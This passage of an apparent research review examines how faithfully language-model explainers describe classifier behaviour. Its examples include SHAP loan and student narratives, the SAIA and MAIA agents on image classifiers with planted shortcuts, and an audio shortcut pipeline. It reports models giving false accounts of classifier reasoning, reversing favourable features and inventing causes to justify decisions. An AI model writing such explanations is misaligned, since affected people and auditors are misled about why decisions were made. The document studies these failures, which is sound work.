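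The models differed greatly in how often they got the direction right. The figures below are for prompts that also disclosed details such as the person's sex and age, and they are percentages of correct descriptions:

| Model | Feature values | Directions | Directions, German loans | Directions, law school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.3 |
| gpt-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 92.7 | 95.3 |
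| mistral-large-2512 | 95.0 | 89.7 | 81.0 | 97.3 |
| ministral-14b | 92.9 | 76.2 | 67.8 | 92.8 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 60.5 | 89.2 |

Each model had to describe the direction of about 1,200 feature effects, three in each of 400 narratives. claude-sonnet-4-6 got about 17 of them wrong and gpt-4o-mini about 350. Yet gpt-4o-mini copied more than 95% of the feature values correctly, so general carelessness doesn't explain its errors. The models rarely left a feature out. Even ministral-14b mentioned 94% of the top three features, and the best models mentioned nearly all of them. When the narratives went wrong, they usually named the right feature but gave it the wrong effect, which replaced the classifier's reason with a different one.

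Van den Bulck and colleagues use the term "plausible falsehood" for a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP table. Usually, a feature that counted in a person's favour appears in the narrative as a reason for the refusal. Such reversals made up 86% of all sign errors. The two small models, gpt-4o-mini and ministral-14b, described 51–59% of favourable features as reasons for refusal, compared with only 3% for claude-sonnet-4-6.

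Ministral-14b misdescribed at least 51% of the favourable features but only 23.8% of all features, so favourable features can't have been much more than 47% of the total. Random errors would have fallen on them less than half the time, so the 86% can't be explained by nearly all the features being favourable.

The errors were therefore lopsided, but that alone does not show that the models relied on beliefs about particular features. The prompt was to explain why the person had been refused, so a model that ignored the signs and presented every feature as a reason for refusal would make the same kind of error, whatever its beliefs about savings or experience. The individual cases help to distinguish these two explanations.

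### Expectations about a feature and reasons made to fit the outcome

When Van den Bulck and colleagues read the faulty narratives, they found two sources of error. Sometimes the language model followed its expectation about a feature instead of the table. At other times it distorted the facts to justify the decision.

The clearest example of an expectation shaping the narrative comes from the Saudi employees. The classifier treated one to five years of work experience as a sign that a person would stay, so it counted in the employee's favour every time. In 37 of 39 cases, however, gpt-4o-mini presented it as a drawback, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". That is false as an account of this classifier, though many employers would agree with the remark. An employee who believed it might wait a few years before applying again, and the extra years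 could make the prediction worse.

To test whether age caused the error, the researchers relabelled young employees as older and changed nothing else. Afterwards, gpt-4o-mini described the direction of the most important feature correctly in 32% of cases, compared with 34% before. The stated age made no real difference, so the error came from the rest of the profile. The model still got the direction right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men, because 53% of the women and only 26% of the men had one to five years of experience.

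Expectations also seem to explain many of the errors on German loans. Three values sound bad but counted in the applicant's favour: no checking account, no known savings, and a credit history labelled "critical". They accounted for 43% of the sign errors in that dataset. gpt-4o-mini never described them correctly, although it was right about more than 40% of favourable features across all four datasets. If it had presented every feature as a reason for refusal, it should have been wrong about the other favourable features just as often.

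The student narratives show the influence of the outcome alone. In a third of the student cases, the three most important features all pushed towards passing, yet the student still received remedial classes. This can happen because the threshold for remedial classes was only a 10% chance of failing, and SHAP values measure departures from the average prediction. Suppose the average predicted risk is 30%, and a student's three main features lower it by 8, 5 and 4 points while the others cancel out. The remaining risk is 13%, which is still above the threshold. A good narrative would explain that none of the main features counted against the student and that the school had set a low threshold for intervening. The prompt included both the probability and the threshold, so a model had enough information to write this.

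mistral-large-2512 and ministral-14b often turned the favourable features into risks instead. Students who had never failed a class read that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". No common belief about education would lead a writer to this sentence, since everyone knows that a clean record is a good sign. Here the table and general knowledge agreed, and the models contradicted both in order to give the decision a reason.

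In the Saudi data, gpt-4o-mini told some employees who had received outside job offers that they "have had limited external offers", and added that this "might suggest a lack of confidence in your current role". It did so in 6 of 38 cases when the prompt disclosed details such as sex and age, and in 20 of 38 when the prompt left them out. Van den Bulck and colleagues count this as justifying the outcome. The evidence is weaker than for the students, because gpt-4o-mini might have copied the wrong value from the prompt and then found a reason that fit it. The prompt showed the most common values among accepted employees beside each employee's own, and gpt-4o-mini had replaced the employee's value with the most common one.

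The same model sometimes cited a cause that the classifier had no data on. The student prompts included each student's health and the fact that the classifier had not used it. gpt-4o-mini still mentioned health in 28% of its narratives for students in poor health and 2% for those in good health. In nearly half of these mentions, the model claimed that health affected the outcome, for example because it "can significantly affect your ability to focus and perform well in school". Relabelling healthy students as having bad health raised the share of their narratives that mentioned health from 2% to 44%.

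The two sources of error would hide different things from an auditor looking for shortcuts. Expectations about features would disguise an odd input wherever it appeared, even in correct decisions. A tendency to justify the outcome would mislead the auditor most when the listed features do not support the decision, which is when the auditor especially needs an accurate account.

Narratives for favourable decisions would help show whether a model fits its reasons to the outcome or follows its expectations. If a bank approves a loan and the table shows that a "critical" credit history helped, a model that fits the outcome should report the sign correctly, and one that follows its expectations should reverse it. Van den Bulck and colleagues studied only adverse decisions. The altered-table experiment included both favourable and adverse decisions, but Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues did not report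 the restored signs separately for each outcome.

### Stronger models and corrected drafts

The most expensive models made the fewest sign errors. Output from claude-sonnet-4-6 cost $7.50 per million tokens at the time of the study, compared with $0.30 for gpt-4o-mini and $0.10 for ministral-14b. Ministral-14b is newer than gpt-4.1 but made about four times as many sign errors, so age does not explain the pattern. The study tested only five models, too few to show whether size, training or something else made the difference.

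Even the better models were less accurate on values that sounded bad. In the German loan data, claude-sonnet-4-6 and gpt-4.1 were right 80–94% of the time on the three misleading values, compared with 98.0% and 92.7%, respectively, across all features. Greater capability seems to have made the bias much smaller without removing it.

Despite its 98.6%, claude-sonnet-4-6 might still fail the altered-table test. GPT-4o described 98–99% of directions correctly on genuine tables in 2024 and still restored about 30% of the reversed signs. A model with a strong bias can be highly accurate when few signs contradict common sense. If one sign in twenty does, and the model reverses 30% of those and no others, it will get only 1.5% of all signs wrong.

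For the same reason, the error rates in the two studies can't be compared directly. Every sign in the altered tables was the opposite of what the classifier had learned, while the genuine tables mixed odd signs with ordinary ones, so GPT-4o's 30% and the 28.8% of directions that gpt-4o-mini got wrong in 2026 are similar figures from different tests. The 51–59% figure covers only favourable features in adverse decisions. The studies also used different language models and prompts, and shared only the loan and student datasets.

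No one appears to have published an altered-table test on models released in 2025 or 2026. In the nearest later work, *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) used genuine tables for 100 cases from five datasets. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each described 98% of the directions correctly in their first drafts, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp 97%, Mistral Medium 3.1 93% and Llama 3.3 70B 92%. These figures are no better than those for the models of 2024, but they don't show a lack of progress, because two of the datasets were new and each language model extracted the claims from its own narratives, sometimes wrongly.

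He and Martens also read the faulty narratives and sorted them by cause. One category, "Counterintuitive Feature Influence", covers cases where the writer follows common sense even though the table contradicts it. In their example, a lack of family support raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the narrative presented it as a disadvantage. The researchers assigned errors to categories by judgement, and they admit that the boundaries are not always clear.

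Most of these errors disappeared once the writer received feedback. A language model extracted the claims from a draft, a program compared them with the table, and the feedback identified the features that the writer had described wrongly. In one set of 100 narratives, which an older DeepSeek model had drafted and Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised, the share of correct directions rose from 95.8% to 100% after two rounds. The number of narratives with any error in rank, sign or value fell from 30 to 3. The feedback in this version said only that a sign was wrong, without giving the correct one. The reviser could therefore find the odd direction in the table and report it. A few errors persisted, including one in a student narrative where DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp kept reversing a counterintuitive sign even after feedback that gave the correct one.

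The narratives became less accurate when He and Martens gave some versions of the system a further reviewer, which had to improve the flow of the text and did not see the table. This reviewer sometimes recommended reversing an effect so that the story would agree with common sense. With it, 25 to 28 of the 100 narratives still contained an error after two rounds of revision by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the damage was to the order of importance, because the reviewer tended to group favourable features together. Even so, the results show that a pipeline can introduce errors when it rewards a smooth story separately from a true one.

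Automatic correction needs a table of the right answer for every feature. A program can check a plus or minus sign against such a table, but not a description of what a set of images or text passages has in common.

### Odd signs and approval

The direction in which a feature moves a prediction may contradict common sense and still reflect sound evidence. If parents help most when a child is struggling, for example, a lack of family support would reasonably suggest that a student is doing well. A writer who reverses that direction in an explanation hides a real pattern in the data rather than a defect in the classifier.

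The label can also be wrong. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the German loan data, comes with a warning that the widely used version has "severe errors in the coding information". Van den Bulck and colleagues used that older version. If "critical" is one of the wrong labels, a classifier that counted a "critical" credit history in an applicant's favour might have learned something sensible about reliable borrowers. A narrative that presented that history as a reason for refusal would then hide the one clue that could lead someone to the labelling error.

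Conversely, a shortcut can have an unsurprising sign, like the portable scanner that raised the pneumonia score. A language model could report that direction correctly every time and never object to the scanner. Sign accuracy therefore measures whether an explainer will report a reason that sounds wrong. To flag such a reason, the explainer must also recognise it as a likely defect.

Neither the altered-table experiment nor the 2026 audit tested that further step. Both scored a narrative as faithful if the ranks, signs and values were right, so an approving narrative could get full marks. One that did, by claude-sonnet-4-6, was about a refused loan. It correctly reported that the applicant's "critical" credit history had helped the application, then explained that more than 40% of approved borrowers had the same history. The statistic came from the prompt and made the sign look normal, but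 nothing in the letter would have suggested to a developer that the label or the classifier might be wrong. This omission shouldn't count as a failure, because the prompt asked for a letter to the applicant, not an audit.

He and Martens quote a narrative that goes further. A student's perfect attendance had slightly lowered the predicted chance of passing. The writer kept this odd negative effect and suggested that perfect attendance "may signal other unmeasured factors". The reviewer responsible for flow proposed a clearer version: "The model associates zero absences with other unmeasured risk factors". That edit turned a guess into a claim about the classifier that no SHAP table could support. In another case, the same reviewer proposed adding the word "paradoxically" where a patient's below-average age had raised the predicted risk of diabetes. The word alerts the reader that something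 is strange but doesn't suggest a fault.

The experiment that comes closest to measuring false reassurance altered the classifier's inputs, not the table. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 write narratives about forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. The same two models then acted as judges in place of human readers. In one of five tasks, the inputs were unlike the training data, and the judge had to recognise that the forecast was unreliable. Judges were worse at this with a narrative than without one, which Lukassen and colleagues attribute to the narratives rationalising the anomalous inputs. The narratives did not improve accuracy in any of the other four tasks either.

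An anomalous input differs from a shortcut because it can mislead a classifier that works well on ordinary data. A language model also may not judge as a person would. Still, the result concerns warnings that did not reach the judge, and sign accuracy cannot measure that. A comparable test for shortcuts would need a classifier with a known defect, so that the experimenter could check whether the explainer missed the defect, gave a different reason in its place or presented it as reasonable.

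## Experiments on image and sound classifiers with planted shortcuts

A planted shortcut is one that researchers build into a model on purpose, so they know the right explanation in advance. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, planted shortcuts in 130 image classifiers and tested whether an automated explainer could find them. Their explainer, SAIA, collects its own evidence by experiment rather than putting an attribution table into prose.

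### An explainer that runs experiments

SAIA is a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that writes and runs short programs. It receives a classifier and the name of the object the classifier should detect. Its programs can look up the highest-scoring real photographs, generate new pictures from a written description, edit existing pictures, and get the classifier's score for any of them. SAIA proposes several hypotheses, then tests and revises them until it reaches a conclusion.

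To test the conclusion, another language model then describes ten pictures that should score high if the conclusion is true and ten that should score low, all containing the object. An image generator draws the pictures and the classifier scores them. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, SAIA studies the pictures that contradicted its conclusion and starts another round. It can take up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four.

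Li and colleagues illustrate this with a suit detector. SAIA first concluded that the detector relied on corporate settings, a sensible context for suits. But some pictures without an office scored high, and some with one scored low. SAIA then tested the camera angle and the wearer's gender, and found that the detector relied on the wearer being a man. New pictures that fitted this conclusion scored 0.65 to 0.75, while pictures chosen to contradict it scored 0.17 to 0.27. Without the check, SAIA would have reported the office setting and missed the gender bias.

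The check helps because it produces new scores, and new evidence can overturn a strong prior. A model that only writes that it is looking again may get no new evidence. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* tested vision-language models that write phrases such as "let me check the figure again" while they reason. When the researchers replaced the image with a similar one that had a different meaning, the models overwhelmingly missed the swap, and their accuracy fell by up to 60%.

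### Simpler explainers for comparison

Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three simpler explainers. The simplest, in the style of the older system MILAN, describes the highest-scoring photographs without running experiments. The second, in the style of the system MAIA, runs experiments with SAIA's tools and language model but does not check its conclusion. The third, a multi-agent version, runs ten MAIA-style agents independently and keeps the conclusion that best predicts the classifier's scores.

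MILAN describes single neurons in vision models. As *CoSy* (2024) explains, it chooses the description *s* of a set of images *E* that maximises

score(*s*) = log p(*s* | *E*) − λ log p(*s*)

Here p(*s* | *E*) is the probability that a captioning model gives the description after processing the images, and p(*s*) is the probability that a language model gives it without any images. λ sets how much the formula penalises common phrases. Suppose "a dog" has a probability of 0.30 with the images and 0.02 without them, while "a dog on a beach" has 0.10 and 0.0005. "A dog" scores higher when λ = 0, but "a dog on a beach" scores higher when λ = 1, because the ratio of its two probabilities is 200, compared with 15 for "a dog".

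By Bayes' rule, setting λ to 1 would cancel the prior entirely if both probabilities were accurate. MILAN can therefore avoid favoring a description just because it is familiar. But if every top image shows a dog on a beach, MILAN still cannot determine how the neuron responds to a dog indoors.

Even without experiments, such descriptions can expose a shortcut that is easy to see and name. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) trained a classifier on images containing spurious text. The classifier reached 69.9% accuracy on ordinary test images but only 58.8% on images with misleading text. The researchers used MILAN's descriptions to find neurons that responded to text, and removing such neurons recovered 4.9 of the 11.1 percentage points lost.

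Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, introduced MAIA, which also runs experiments. To limit confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs, MAIA can pass its results to a fresh copy of its language model, which describes them without access to the earlier experiments. The researchers tested MAIA on artificial neurons whose behaviour they had set themselves. Human judges found its descriptions closer to the truth than MILAN's in 73% of comparisons, and closer than human experts' in 53%. The researchers nevertheless warn that people must supervise MAIA to catch confirmation bias and conclusions drawn from too few images.

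### How the planted shortcuts work

Each of the 130 classifiers combines two existing models. An object detector scores how clearly a picture shows the object, and an attribute detector checks for a condition, such as a beach behind a bird. If the object is missing, the classifier returns a random number between 0 and 0.1. Otherwise, it returns the object detector's score, multiplied by 1 − α if the picture doesn't meet the condition, where α is the discount factor.

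For an apron detector that prefers women, a picture in which the apron scores 0.80 would produce these results:

| Picture | Weak shortcut (α = 0.5) | Strong shortcut (α = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Woman wearing the apron | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Man wearing the apron | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Woman without an apron | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |

With the strong shortcut, a man in an apron scores no higher than a picture with no apron in it.

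The 18 types of shortcut cover five colours, two materials, six settings, the state of the object, and whether a person in the picture is female, male, young or old. For example, one bus detector responds more strongly to red buses, a cat detector to kitchens, and an umbrella detector to open umbrellas.

With this design, Li and colleagues know the correct answer and can vary the shortcut's strength, but they test only one kind of defect. The bird detector gives birds on beaches a higher score but never detects a bird on an empty beach. The classifier that relied on a copyright tag had a worse defect, because the tag alone could make it detect a horse. SAIA's check would be poorly suited to that defect because all twenty pictures it uses contain the object.

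### How well SAIA did

Li and colleagues graded explanations mainly by a predictiveness score. As in SAIA's own check, a language model uses the explanation to describe ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low. The researchers then set a threshold that divides the classifier's actual scores into high and low. The predictiveness score is the share of the twenty pictures that land on the predicted side of the threshold.

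Suppose the apron detector responds more strongly to women, but an explainer concludes that it responds more strongly to kitchens. If six of the ten kitchen pictures and six of the ten other pictures show women, the explanation is right about six kitchen pictures and four others. It scores 10 out of 20, or 50%, the same as guessing. The correct explanation would score 100% if the generator drew every picture as described.

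SAIA's average score rose over successive rounds and approached the score of the correct descriptions, for both weak and strong shortcuts. It beat all three simpler explainers by a clear margin. The most informative comparison is with the multi-agent version, which also had ten attempts and kept the best, so SAIA's advantage must come partly from learning from its failed predictions.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward SAIA, because SAIA's internal check is nearly the same as the test. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 choose which of two explanations was closer in meaning to the correct one. For strong shortcuts, it chose SAIA's explanation in 59% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the rival method, which is a modest advantage over the 50% expected if there were no difference.

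### Aprons on women and aprons on men

Thirty of the classifiers are detectors whose shortcuts match a stereotype about gender or age. For example, they respond more strongly to aprons on women, ties on men, laptops with young people and glasses on old people. Another 30 detect the same objects with the pairings reversed, so the apron detector responds more strongly to aprons on men and the tie detector to ties on women. An unbiased explainer with equally good evidence should do equally well on both sets of detectors.

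SAIA's explanations of the reversed detectors had lower predictiveness scores, whether the shortcuts were weak or strong. But the scores improved over successive rounds, and Li and colleagues conclude that SAIA can discover shortcuts that do not match familiar patterns. They plot the scores without listing the values, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

Li and colleagues think confirmation bias is the likely cause. SAIA's language model learned common associations in training, and these may limit which hypotheses it generates. The difference appeared even though SAIA, like MAIA, could get image descriptions from a model that was not given the hypotheses.

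Another possible explanation is that the image generator draws unusual scenes badly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the reversed detectors are unfamiliar cases for both the generator and the language model. Image quality does affect such agents' descriptions. Rott Shaham and colleagues got better descriptions from MAIA when they replaced its image generator with a stronger one.

Wrongly drawn pictures could lower the score of a correct explanation. Suppose SAIA correctly concludes that a detector scores aprons higher when men wear them. The test then needs ten pictures of men in aprons, and if the generator draws women in three of them, the explanation can score at most 17 out of 20. For a detector that scores aprons higher on women, the low-scoring pictures could show aprons hanging on hooks, which are easy to draw. If they instead showed men in aprons, the generator's mistakes would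 affect both detectors equally. Li and colleagues report how well the correct descriptions scored on the benchmark as a whole. The same figure for the reversed detectors alone would show how much the pictures affected their scores.

The image generator's bias might even make a reversed detector's shortcut easier to find. When SAIA requests "a person wearing a tie", the generator almost always draws a man. If the detector scores men higher, all these pictures score high and give no sign that gender matters. If it scores women higher, the generated pictures score low while the highest-scoring real photographs show women, which is a useful clue.

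An experiment by Li and colleagues fits this reasoning. Using the tie detector that prefers men, they replaced "a person" in SAIA's requests with either "a man" or "a woman", varying the share of "a man" from none to all. SAIA found the shortcut every time, but it needed more rounds when the pictures mostly showed men. The experiment covered only one detector and did not show whether the generator can draw a rare scene when the request is explicit.

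The researchers also replaced half of SAIA's picture requests with blank text, so that the generator drew something unrelated. In 80% of these corrupted trials, SAIA detected the problem and either changed its method or ignored the pictures. However, an unrelated picture is easy to detect, and SAIA might miss a subtler error, such as the generator turning a man's apron into an ordinary shirt.

SAIA could also misread a picture that the generator drew correctly. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested vision-language models on images altered to contradict common expectations. The models generally did better on the original images. When many of them erred on the altered images, they gave the expected answer much more often than a vague or noncommittal one. An agent with this weakness might record a man in an apron as a woman and then reason correctly from that false record.

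The final explanations would help distinguish these possibilities. If the pictures were at fault, SAIA would often write "aprons on men" and still get a low score. If its expectations were at fault, it would write "aprons on women" or something neutral, such as "aprons in kitchens". GPT-4's comparisons with the correct descriptions could show which happened, but Li and colleagues do not report them separately for the reversed detectors.

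The difference might also exaggerate the harm from expectations, because an explainer that guessed the stereotype would be right about every ordinary detector and wrong about every reversed one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns more generally that common tests of such agents can conceal memorised answers and reliance on superficial cues. SAIA's results on the reversed detectors therefore better measure what it learns from experiments. Testing detectors whose preferences match no stereotype would show how much of the difference comes from lucky guesses and how much from misleading expectations.

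Whatever the cause, an auditor using SAIA would be more likely to learn about a familiar bias than an odd one. A lower score does not show whether the explanation left out the bias or named the wrong one, since an explanation that mentions only kitchens and one that wrongly names women could both predict badly.

### Classifiers with two shortcuts

Li and colleagues built ten further classifiers with two shortcuts each. Five gave a full score only if the picture had both attributes, such as a wooden bench on a beach. The other five needed just one of the two. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two kinds of bench detector would behave like this:

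| Bench | Needs both | Needs either |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden, on a beach | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Metal, on a beach | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Wooden, in a city | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Metal, in a city | 0.08 | 0.08 |

For the five classifiers that needed both attributes, SAIA identified both in four cases and only one in the fifth. The MAIA-style agent found one attribute in four of these cases and never found both. For the five classifiers where either attribute was enough, SAIA found both attributes in one case, a single attribute in another and neither in the remaining three. The MAIA-style agent found a single attribute in two of these cases and neither in three.

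Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA struggled with the second kind because it stopped after finding one attribute. That could explain why it found only one attribute for one classifier, but not why it found none for three others. The table suggests another reason. If an image shows a wooden bench on a beach, the score drops only when both attributes are changed together, so an agent that changes one at a time may conclude that neither matters.

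For this bench detector, SAIA concluded that the classifier preferred "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". This is a substitution, because the explanation sounds like a description of a typical bench and mentions neither wood nor beaches. Li and colleagues presume that SAIA was misled because traditional park benches are often wooden. If so, the mistake came from attributes that occur together in pictures, and may not have involved a bias toward sensible explanations.

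### Scientists in laboratories

SAIA's instructions make it unlikely to present a shortcut as sensible. The prompt describes its task as "to reveal biases in the classifier's behavior" and lists contextual, demographic, technical and spurious biases. One sample answer is that a dog classifier "has a bias to prefer white dogs". The final answer must be a "bias description". By contrast, the OpenAI prompt for describing neurons does not mention the possibility that a neuron is defective.

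All 130 classifiers had a planted shortcut, so the benchmark does not measure how often SAIA would flag a classifier without one. Li and colleagues state that SAIA's goal is to reveal which features a classifier relies on, leaving practitioners to decide whether that reliance is harmful in a particular use.

They had to make that decision when they applied SAIA to two widely used models, CLIP and YOLOv8. They used CLIP to score how well a picture matches a phrase such as "A picture of a scientist". SAIA reported that CLIP relies on traditional laboratory settings to recognise scientists and on classrooms to recognise teachers. They used YOLOv8 to detect objects in road scenes, where it favoured cyclists seen from behind or at a 45-degree angle, and pedestrians at crosswalks.

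To make sure that these findings did not depend on artificial pictures, Li and colleagues also chose real photographs with and without each attribute. The average scores were:

| Model and concept | Generated, with attribute | Generated, without | Real, with attribute | Real, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
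| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

All five differences kept their direction in real photographs, though the difference for wine glasses almost disappeared and the difference for pedestrians doubled. But real photographs can differ in many ways at once. If pedestrians away from crosswalks were also smaller or partly hidden, the crosswalk would account for only some of the difference between 0.49 and 0.07.

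The finding about scientists is probably accurate, but it is unclear whether it reveals a defect. A laboratory makes it more likely that the person in a photograph is a scientist, and a competent judge would often take it into account. CLIP's reliance on laboratories would not be a problem for someone collecting pictures of laboratory work, but someone who wanted pictures of all kinds of scientists would miss geologists in the field and mathematicians at a blackboard. The description "CLIP relies on laboratory settings" would be equally faithful in both cases, and an explainer with a different prompt could present this reliance as evidence that CLIP understands what scientists do.

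The search for bias can also push an explanation towards criticism. SAIA reported that CLIP recognises teachers by "authority signals in conventional classroom settings rather than actual pedagogical engagement". The scores support a preference for classrooms, but they do not establish that CLIP responds to authority. Testing that would require pictures that vary the teacher's apparent authority while the classroom stays the same.

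Rott Shaham and colleagues went a step further and gave MAIA a standard by which to reject features. They used a classifier of four dog breeds whose training pictures paired each breed with a certain background. In the test pictures, the pairings were different. They prompted MAIA to run experiments on 50 neurons and decide which ones robustly predicted a single breed, whatever the background. MAIA kept 22. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on those neurons:

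| Neurons used | Accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 73.1% |
| The 50 that MAIA examined | 77.9% |
| 22 chosen at random | 70.5% |
| 22 chosen by a statistical method | 75.7% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | 83.7% |

MAIA did this without any pictures that broke the usual pairings, except those it made itself. With a balanced set of pictures, the statistical method reached 86.5% accuracy using 22 neurons. MAIA's result shows that an agent can usefully distinguish a dog from its background when someone has told it which of the two matters. It doesn't show how many of the 28 neurons MAIA rejected actually depended on the background, because accuracy measures only the combined effect of MAIA's choices.

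### Laughter in place of applause

Li and colleagues assembled their shortcuts by hand. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) instead let sound classifiers learn shortcuts from contaminated training data, which is how most shortcuts arise.

Their classifiers distinguished applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. For each of these targets, the researchers chose another sound that often accompanies it: laughter for applause, a clock for dogs, wind for birds, male speech for cars and female speech for liquids. They then built two datasets for each pair, a contaminated one in which every clip of the target also contained the accompanying sound and a clean one in which none did. The clips of the other four classes were the same in both datasets and did not contain the accompanying sound. They trained one classifier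 on each of the ten datasets, using 500 clips per class.

A classifier trained on contaminated data may not learn the shortcut, so Bolaños and colleagues tested for it. They ran each contaminated classifier on two test sets, one in which the target clips contained the accompanying sound and one in which they did not. They measured performance by averaging the share of target clips that the classifier recognised and the share of other clips that it rejected. A classifier that never reported the target would score 0.5. The researchers concluded that a classifier had learned the shortcut if it performed significantly worse without the accompanying sound.

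| Target and accompanying sound | Contaminated classifier, with sound | Contaminated classifier, without | Clean classifier, with sound | Clean classifier, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.801 | 0.899 |
| Dog and clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.821 | 0.856 |
| Bird and wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.762 |
| Car and male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | 0.813 | 0.807 |
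| Liquid and female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.829 | 0.829 |

By this test, four classifiers had learned their shortcuts, but the dog classifier had not. Without the women's voices, the liquid classifier did little better than one that never reported liquid.

The two test sets use different clips of the target, so one set might be harder than the other, and the clean classifiers help check for this. The clean bird classifier could not have learned the wind shortcut, but it also did worse on clips without wind, by 0.083. Nearly half of the contaminated bird classifier's fall of 0.176 might therefore be unrelated to wind. The margins of error are about as large as the 0.083 difference, but the wind shortcut may well have been weaker than it looked.

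### From sound clips to a list of concepts

To explain a classifier, Bolaños and colleagues first found the parts of each clip that mattered most. They divided the clip into tenth-of-a-second segments, silenced different combinations of them and recorded how the classifier's output changed. They then kept the most important 10% of segments and silenced the rest.

Six audio-language models then captioned what was left. For each model, a text-only language model read the captions of 30 clips per class and listed five concepts. The prompt required each concept to recur in several captions and to be absent from the other classes. The pipeline kept a concept only if at least three of the six audio-language models had independently produced it.

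These are the concepts that remained, with the number of models that agreed on each:

| Target and accompanying sound | Clean classifier | Contaminated classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | Beep (4), applause (3), crowd noise (3), explosion (3) | Laughter (5), applause (4) |
| Dog and clock | Dog barking (6), animal sounds (3) | Dog barking (6), sneezing (4), grunting (4), whimpering (4) |
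| Bird and wind | Bird chirping (6) | Bird chirping (4), continuous sound (3) |
| Car and male speech | Car engine (4), vehicle horn (3) | Male speech (5), car engine (4) |
| Liquid and female speech | Water flowing (5) | Speaking (4), water splashing (3) |

The pipeline clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts. For the fourth, wind in the bird classifier, it gave the accurate but much vaguer label "continuous sound". This label doesn't replace wind with a different feature, and an auditor could hear the wind by playing the clips, but might skip that step if rushed.

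The pipeline left more room to report a shortcut than those that must describe a feature in one phrase, because it could list applause and laughter together without identifying which was the real cause. The captioning models also had an easier task than an explainer that must justify a decision. They were prompted to describe the sounds they received, and laughter is an ordinary sound in a recording.

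The contrast between classes may also have helped. A summary of applause clips could easily focus on clapping and the audience, but the prompt called for whatever set those clips apart from the others. Laughter met that condition because Bolaños and colleagues had kept it out of the other four classes. In an ordinary collection, people might speak in clips of cars, dogs and running water. Speech would then be too common to meet the prompt's condition, even if the car classifier relied on it.

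Agreement filters out mistakes that only one or two models make, but not mistakes that several share, such as when three models described applause as an explosion. It can also discard a correct answer. Audio Flamingo Next identified the wind, but the other models didn't, so the word was dropped. On its own, that model produced the expected concept for all ten classifiers, while the worst model, Qwen3-Omni, did so for six. Bolaños and colleagues defend the agreement rule by arguing that nobody can know beforehand which model will be best on a new problem.

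They report no false alarms, but they define a false alarm narrowly, as the pipeline naming an accompanying sound for a classifier that had not learned to rely on it. The pipeline gave the clean applause classifier the labels "beep" and "explosion" as well as "applause", and an auditor might reasonably suspect a defect. Half of the 30 explained clips had labels related to music, and the researchers think that music cut off abruptly sounded like a beep. If so, the method of preparing the evidence created a sound that was not in the original recording. They treat such discoveries as a strength, because the pipeline can expose patterns that nobody planted. But they did not test whether the classifier relied on music, so "beep" could be either a discovery or a false alarm.

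Bolaños and colleagues also point out that the shortcut concepts were absent from the clean classifiers' lists. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the clean applause clips contained no laughter, so a pipeline that simply captioned the clips would also have left it out. The dog classifier is more informative because its clips contained clocks that it had not learned to rely on, and the pipeline did not mention them. A stronger test would apply the clean applause classifier to clips with laughter. If the pipeline describes what a classifier uses, laughter should be missing from the list, or at least much less prominent.

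Four learned shortcuts are also too few for a precise estimate. A pipeline that could name only 40% of such shortcuts would have an 18% chance of naming at least three of four, and one that could name 95% would have a 19% chance of missing at least one. Six classifiers had no planted shortcut, and a pipeline that raised false alarms for 20% of such classifiers would have about a one in four chance of raising none in six. All four shortcuts were everyday sounds that naturally accompany their targets, so the experiment did not test whether the pipeline would do worse with a strange one, such as a faint electrical hum from one recording studio.

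## Can a model tell a shortcut from legitimate context?

An auditor who learns that a sound classifier relies on laughter to detect applause still has to decide whether that is a defect. If a language model makes the decision, it may accept a shortcut or wrongly flag legitimate context. No published study appears to isolate the first error by measuring how often a model accepts a shortcut even when given an explanation that correctly identifies it. Several systems use a model to make this kind of judgement, but most of their results also depend on whether the model noticed the shortcut.

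### Human labels for ImageNet

The largest set of human judgements covers ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Singla and Feizi labelled features for 232 of the classes in a dataset called Salient ImageNet. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) extended the labels to all 1,000 in *Spuriosity Rankings*. For each class, they took the five neurons near the end of an image classifier that contributed most to the score for that class. Five paid online workers judged each of the 5,000 class-neuron pairs.

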